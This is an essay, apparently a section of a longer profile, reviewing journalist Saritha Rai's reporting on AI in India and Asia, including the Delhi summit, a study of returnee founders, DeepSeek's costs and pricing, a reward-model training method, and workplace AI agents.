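In her preview of the summit, which NDTV ran as *India Eyes Big Role In Shaping AI Future With Mega Tech Chiefs Summit* (2026), Rai wrote that Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted India to have a place in the race to develop frontier models, the most capable ones. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the information technology ministry, described a more practical plan, in which India would add AI to its existing digital systems for identity, payments, health care and education, and so "compress decades of development into years". He expected other countries to adopt the results. As a precedent, Rai cited the Philippines, Morocco and Uganda, which were building national identity systems on MOSIP, an open-source platform inspired by Aadhaar.

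She also reported analysts' concern that years of low spending on research might hold India back. Aakrit Vaish, who founded an AI investment fund, wanted stronger research so that "we aren't just a testing lab for Silicon Valley's algorithms".

The government also proposed a "global AI commons", a shared collection of AI applications for developing countries, according to Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026). Singh said AI should not become "private infrastructure controlled by a few companies". Yet the summit's biggest promises came from large companies. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the total boost at $200 billion, and Ambani alone had pledged $110 billion over seven years.

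Rai seems to have written little about Indian AI rules or safety. Her summit preview mentions neither, although the summit series began in Britain in 2023 with safety as its subject. NDTV's author pages, including *Saritha Rai Bloomberg*, list 25 of her articles from August 2023 to April 2026, and none is mainly about either topic in India. NDTV chooses what it republishes, so the list may not be representative, but regulation was part of her job. There was also news to cover, as Krishnan (2026) wrote in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* that India was still working out how to enforce responsible use at home.

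### Engineers and founders

Soon after starting the AI beat, Rai met Deepak Kapoor, a data engineer who was studying language models and thought a job in AI could easily double his salary (Rai, 2023). By March 2025, American AI companies were competing for engineers like him in Bangalore. Transport Topics' *Motive to Hire Hundreds as AI Firms Follow Big Tech to India*, a reprint of her story, reported that Motive, which makes software for managing vehicle fleets, would hire more than 300 people there over two years. Glean planned to triple its 100 engineers, and Abbyy and Cognite were opening offices.

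Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, claimed that Bangalore's "AI talent density" rivalled the Bay Area's. The article included no data on this, and Makani was recruiting in Bangalore. It also cited a forecast by the consulting firm Bain that India would have a shortage of one million skilled AI workers by 2027. The plans Rai listed totalled only about 700 jobs, but many were in research and engineering, unlike the call-centre work she had covered in 2004.

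In February 2026 Rai returned to a subject she had covered in 2005, Indians coming home from America. Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley Wisdom Upended by India Founders, New Study Shows* (2026) opened with evidence that home-grown founders "fare better over the long run" than returnees. The evidence came from *The Indian Returnee Paradox* (Wadhwa, Saxenian and colleagues, 2026), which compared 596 high-tech start-ups founded between 2016 and 2023. The paper took most of its data from Tracxn, a commercial database, and recorded each company's position in late 2023. It counted a start-up as returnee-founded if at least one founder had spent a year or more abroad. By that definition, 395 of the start-ups were domestic and 201 were returnee-founded, including 180 with a founder who had been away for at least two years.

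| Measure | Founder abroad two years or more | Domestic founders only |
|---|---|---|
| Median funding | $441,000 | $113,000 |
| Average funding | $4.1 million | $5.0 million |
| Median valuation | $0.96 million | $0.36 million |
| Average valuation | $11.2 million | $20.5 million |
| Median yearly revenue | $93,000 | $44,000 |
| Average yearly revenue | $0.7 million | $5.4 million |
| Closed by 2023 | 3.9% | 12.2% |
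| Unicorns | 0 | 3 |

The typical returnee start-up did better on every measure, but domestic founders led on averages because a few of their companies were very large. One had revenue of just over $1 billion, which accounts for at least 47 per cent of the domestic average. The three unicorns are also weak evidence of a general advantage, because if founders' backgrounds made no difference, three unicorns drawn at random from the 596 would all be domestic about 29 per cent of the time.

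Rai's opening therefore claimed more than the data supported. The oldest companies were only about seven years old, too young to show long-run results, and the domestic ones had closed three times as often. She reported that returnees found it easier to raise early funding, but wrote that this advantage faded over time. The study found that the advantage disappeared among the very largest companies, but it did not follow companies over time. Its own summary encouraged the stronger reading by linking domestic teams to higher funding, valuation and revenue.

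Infinity Compliance reposted Rai's article, including her interviews. AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor, told Rai she had expected returnees to "dwarf the domestic entrepreneurs". Vivek Wadhwa, an entrepreneur and academic who had returned to build a company, said the results made people like him "look like a bunch of losers", but the medians contradict this. Rai disclosed that the think tank that published the study had significant backing from Reliance. She also reported that academics at Harvard, Cornell and elsewhere had examined the method and that the findings had not changed, but this claim appears to come from the researchers themselves.

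Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledged that their results show correlation, not causation. Some revenue figures were estimates. The study also counted mixed teams as returnees, so its results cannot show whether a local co-founder helped. But its three examples are enough to establish that Indians can build a billion-dollar technology company without having lived abroad.

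## Reporting on Chinese AI, the rest of Asia and AI at work

Rai's new beat also included China. In a May 2024 story that Fortune republished, she quoted Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, as saying that China was still waiting for its "ChatGPT moment". That moment arguably came eight months later with DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that Rai went on to cover repeatedly.

### DeepSeek and the cost of a model

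On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, wiping out $589 billion, a stock market record. Rai and Purnell (2025) explained the fall the same day in *What is China's DeepSeek*. DeepSeek, founded in 2023 by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, had released R1, a model that sets out its reasoning before it answers. The company said R1 matched or beat rival models on several tests, apparently at a fraction of the cost. If so, developers might not need as many of Nvidia's best chips, and American limits on selling those chips to China might not be working.

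The explainer was careful for something written during a panic. Rai and Purnell noted that DeepSeek had not fully detailed its costs and that nobody outside the company knew how much advanced hardware it had. They warned that the app stored its users' data in China, but added that Americans could run the published model themselves without sending data there. They also reported the view that cheaper AI might spread faster and so help the industry. Big American technology companies went on to plan enormous spending for 2026, which fits that view better than it fits the investors' panic.

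The most disputed number was $5.6 million, DeepSeek's figure for training V3, the model underlying R1. OpenAI had spent an estimated $100 million on its most advanced model. On a Bloomberg podcast that May, Rai said scepticism was "warranted" and cited estimates of at least a billion dollars (NDTV transcript, *Who Is The Mysterious Founder Of China's DeepSeek*, 2025).

The $5.6 million probably covered only the last stage of the work, according to El Cronista's *DeepSeek sacude a Silicon Valley*, a Spanish version of Businessweek's June 2025 cover story. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and Liang's hedge fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips, at a cost of $1.4 billion. Three former employees put the number below 20,000. Either estimate is compatible with the $5.6 million, because a company can own many chips and use only a few million dollars' worth of their time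 on one model.

Rai may have worked on the cover story, but this is unconfirmed. She reposted it on Bluesky, and the podcast's host credited "Saritha and her colleagues" with interviewing dozens of people about Liang, which matches the magazine's account of its reporting. The Spanish version has no byline.

Part of DeepSeek's saving came from sparsity, which Rai explained on the podcast. Developers divide a model into groups of "experts" and use only the relevant ones for each query. The host gave DeepSeek somewhat too much credit by saying it had helped pioneer this technique. El Cronista described earlier work at Google and at the French company Mistral, whose model had eight experts and used two at a time. Liang pushed his team to use many more experts, despite an internal debate about whether this would fragment the model's knowledge.

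### How a reward model works

On 7 April 2025 Rai reported that DeepSeek was working with Tsinghua University in Beijing on a new training method. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek and Tsinghua Developing Self-Improving AI Models* (2025) carries the original headline. The research behind it is by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, and concerns reward models, which score the answers of other models. Developers typically use one as follows:

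1. A language model writes several answers to the same question.
2. People mark the best answer. Their choices are called labels.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the highest score to the answer people preferred.
4. The language model answers new questions and the reward model scores the results. A training program then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

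After many rounds of the last step, the language model tends to write answers people would prefer, without anyone having to read each one. The score can be very simple. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes a model evaluated at the online retailer Shopee, the reward model gives an answer 1 if it is at least as good as a reference answer and 0 if it is worse.

A computer program can check a sum or a piece of code, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Liu and colleagues wanted a reward model that could judge both. Their model first writes principles for judging answers to the question, then critiques each answer, then scores it from 1 to 10.

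They trained it in two stages. First they had a model judge the same answers many times, threw out the judgements that disagreed with the labels, and trained on the rest. They also dropped questions that the model always judged correctly, because these were too easy to teach it much. In the second stage, the model received +1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. For example, if the label favours answer A over answer B, scoring A at 8 and B at 6 earns +1, while scoring both at 6 earns −1.

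The trained model can judge the same answers repeatedly, writing different principles each time, and add up the scores. With eight judgements, an answer's total can range from 8 to 80, which allows finer distinctions than a single score out of 10. Another model, trained to recognise unsound critiques, helps decide which judgements count.

"Self-improving" is a poor description of this because it suggests a model that gets better without outside correction, and both training stages relied on labels. Liu and colleagues also tested two existing models that wrote their own principles with nobody checking them. Accuracy fell slightly in three of the four comparisons and rose in the other. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct judgements, accuracy rose in all four, which means the outside check accounted for much of the improvement.

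The method also improved the judge, not the model that writes the answers. The main version of the judge was built on Google's Gemma 2. A better judge could help train a better language model, which might then become a better judge. That loop would justify the headline, but Liu and colleagues emphasised results for judging alone. A year later, *ConsistRM* (2026) still listed dependence on labels as a common limitation of such models. It also described a technique closer to self-improvement, in which a model answers a question many times and treats the majority answer as correct. If the majority is wrong, the model learns the mistake.

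In The Edge Malaysia's *DeepSeek teams up with Tsinghua University to develop self-improving AI models* (2025), only the headline calls the models self-improving, and reporters rarely write their own headlines. The text wrongly expands GRM, the models' name, as "generalist reward modelling", when the paper uses the letters for "generative reward modeling". It also says the aim was to reduce training and lower operating costs. The method can let a smaller model do the work of a larger one, but it does so by computing more at each use. Judging an answer 32 times, the most the researchers tried, takes about 32 times as much computing as judging it once.

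Other researchers soon reported better results. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes a new reward model that averaged 75.1 per cent across five tests, compared with 65.2 per cent for a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's. The new model was trained on 9,000 examples, while DeepSeek's used more than 1.4 million.

### DeepSeek in Africa

In October 2025 Rai reported on DeepSeek's spread in Africa. Her story opened in Nairobi, where a representative of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, was pitching access to DeepSeek together with Huawei's own storage and cloud computing. "DeepSeek is so hot," he told the gathering, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Surge in Africa Reveals China's AI Power Grab*.

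DeepSeek's appeal was mainly its price. It charged 27 cents per million tokens of input and $1.10 per million of output, while OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $5 and $15, according to the story. Adekanmbi, of the African start-up EqualyzAI, exaggerated when he called DeepSeek "orders of magnitude" cheaper, since GPT-4o was 14 to 19 times as expensive on these figures. EqualyzAI itself paid DeepSeek about $2,700 a month for work that would have cost less than five times as much, about $12,500, with GPT-4o.

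Some customers avoided DeepSeek. James Ong'ang'a, who runs the Kenyan education company LoHo Learning, told Bloomberg he did so because the Chinese government could access its users' data, according to ADF Magazine's *China's DeepSeek Chatbot Expansion in Africa Raises Alarms* (2025). ADF belongs to the US military's Africa Command, so it isn't a neutral source on China, but the worry is reasonable for anyone using DeepSeek's own service. A company can avoid the problem by running the model itself, though if it does so on Huawei's cloud, it has to trust Huawei.

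"Power grab" is a strong phrase for selling a cheap product that customers can copy and run elsewhere. American companies were also competing for African users. Google had released a collection of African speech data, and Meta had a translation project covering more than 50 African languages, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026). The better reason for caution came in August 2026, when Fortune ran Rai's report that DeepSeek had raised its prices several-fold. A start-up that had chosen DeepSeek for its price could move to another host, but it could no longer count on saving money.

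### Tsinghua and Sea-Lion

Rai's feature on Tsinghua University followed in November 2025. The university accumulated 4,986 AI patents from 2005 to 2024, or about 250 a year. The number shows that Tsinghua does a great deal of AI research and protects it, but a patent count does not measure how useful or important the inventions are.

DeepSeek's staff are better evidence of what Chinese universities contribute. Rai and Purnell reported Liang's statement to the Chinese outlet 36kr that most of his top researchers were fresh graduates of leading universities in China. Zijun Liu of Tsinghua, first author on the reward-model paper, did that work as a DeepSeek intern. Another intern, Bo Liu, told Businessweek that Liang had let him build the systems for training on human feedback when nobody else at the company was working on them.

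In May 2025 Rai covered Sea-Lion, a $52 million project in Singapore to build language models for South-East Asia. Like Sarvam in India, it aimed to serve languages that the large American models handled less well. She had earlier reported on much larger foreign investments in the region, including $1.7 billion from Microsoft in Indonesia and $1 billion from Google in Thailand, the latter in a story The Japan Times published in October 2024.

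Sea-Lion's total budget was about 5 per cent of Google's pledge and roughly half the estimated cost of training one OpenAI model. That is too little to compete with the most capable models, but it can pay for collecting text in neglected languages and adapting existing models to it. Much of the foreign money was for data centres, which do not by themselves improve a model's grasp of languages such as Thai.

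### Call centres and specialist trainers

In August 2024, twenty years after her stories on Bangalore's call-centre workers, Rai reported that call centres in the Philippines were adopting AI. That month she also wrote about Sarvam's software for businesses in India, which could speak to customers itself. A company can use AI to help its employees answer calls faster or to answer calls without them. Either use can reduce the number of people it needs, but helping employees work faster may also let a call centre win more business.

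Rai also covered jobs that AI created. In December 2024 she reported that AI developers were hiring specialists in Bhutan, India and elsewhere to train models. Earlier training work often meant simple tasks, such as recording sentences or labelling pictures. A specialist can, for example, write a hard physics question and spot the faulty step in a plausible answer. Developers can use such judgements as labels to train a reward model.

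The specialists earned more than earlier trainers but considerably less than data scientists in Silicon Valley, according to NDTV. The same wage gap had brought software work to Bangalore. The Japan Times ran the story under the headline "Secret to AI profitability is hiring a lot more doctorates". Hiring experts raises costs first and pays off only if businesses buy the better models that result. The jobs also may not last. *ConsistRM* described how, by 2026, researchers were looking for ways to have models produce their own training signals and rely less on human labels.

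### Junior

By 2026 Rai was also writing about AI coworkers. On 2 April she covered Junior, an AI coworker that reports on employees to their boss. Junior is a kind of AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Rai had covered Manus, an earlier Chinese agent, in March 2025, when interest centred on what it could do for its user. Junior may serve someone other than the employee who works with it.

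NDTV wrote in its headline that Junior "won't stop snitching", and in its summary that the company's founder, Xiankun Wu, was creating a workplace that "feels both inevitable and unsettling". Rai may not have written either phrase. "Snitching" wrongly blames the agent, because the employer decides whether to install it and what to do with its reports. "Inevitable" is more doubtful than "unsettling", because an agent that chases late work has to track who is late but doesn't have to tell a manager.

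### Her own statements about AI

Rai's most substantial public comments on AI are in the May 2025 podcast. She thought it "too early to call a winner" between the United States and China, but said she would not have called the race close a year earlier. She said necessity had pushed Chinese developers to build good models despite the American chip restrictions. Her examples support the claim that the restrictions had not stopped these developers, but don't show that they did better than they would have with more chips. Liang had named access to the best chips as his main constraint.

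She came closest to discussing the risks of AI when she talked about who controls it. She described a fear "around the world" that one or two companies would end up in charge, and thought DeepSeek was trying to send the message that AI should be "much more democratic". She was partly describing other people's views, though she seemed sympathetic to them. She also saw a commercial motive, saying that Chinese models would have found fewer buyers if they had been closed and as expensive as American ones, and that giving them away was a way to "cut out your competitor".

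Publishing a model spreads control because nobody can easily take it back, but a company that publishes models to win customers may stop once it has them. Rai noted that it was unclear whether DeepSeek wanted to make money. The price rise she reported in August 2026 suggests that it did. By that November, after DeepSeek had raised funds, Liang was worth an estimated $55 billion.

Rai also said that DeepSeek's unmodified models gave bland, official answers about Taiwan or Xi Jinping, but that developers abroad could retrain them to suit their own cultures. The American search company Perplexity, for example, had trained a version of R1 to remove signs of Chinese censorship. Rai presented this freedom to retrain the models as a reason for DeepSeek's rapid adoption, and did not mention that it also lets people remove safeguards against misuse.

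Rai does not appear to have said publicly whether or how governments should regulate AI. On the podcast, she discussed how China's censorship rules and America's export controls affect the AI race, but did not say whether she supported them.
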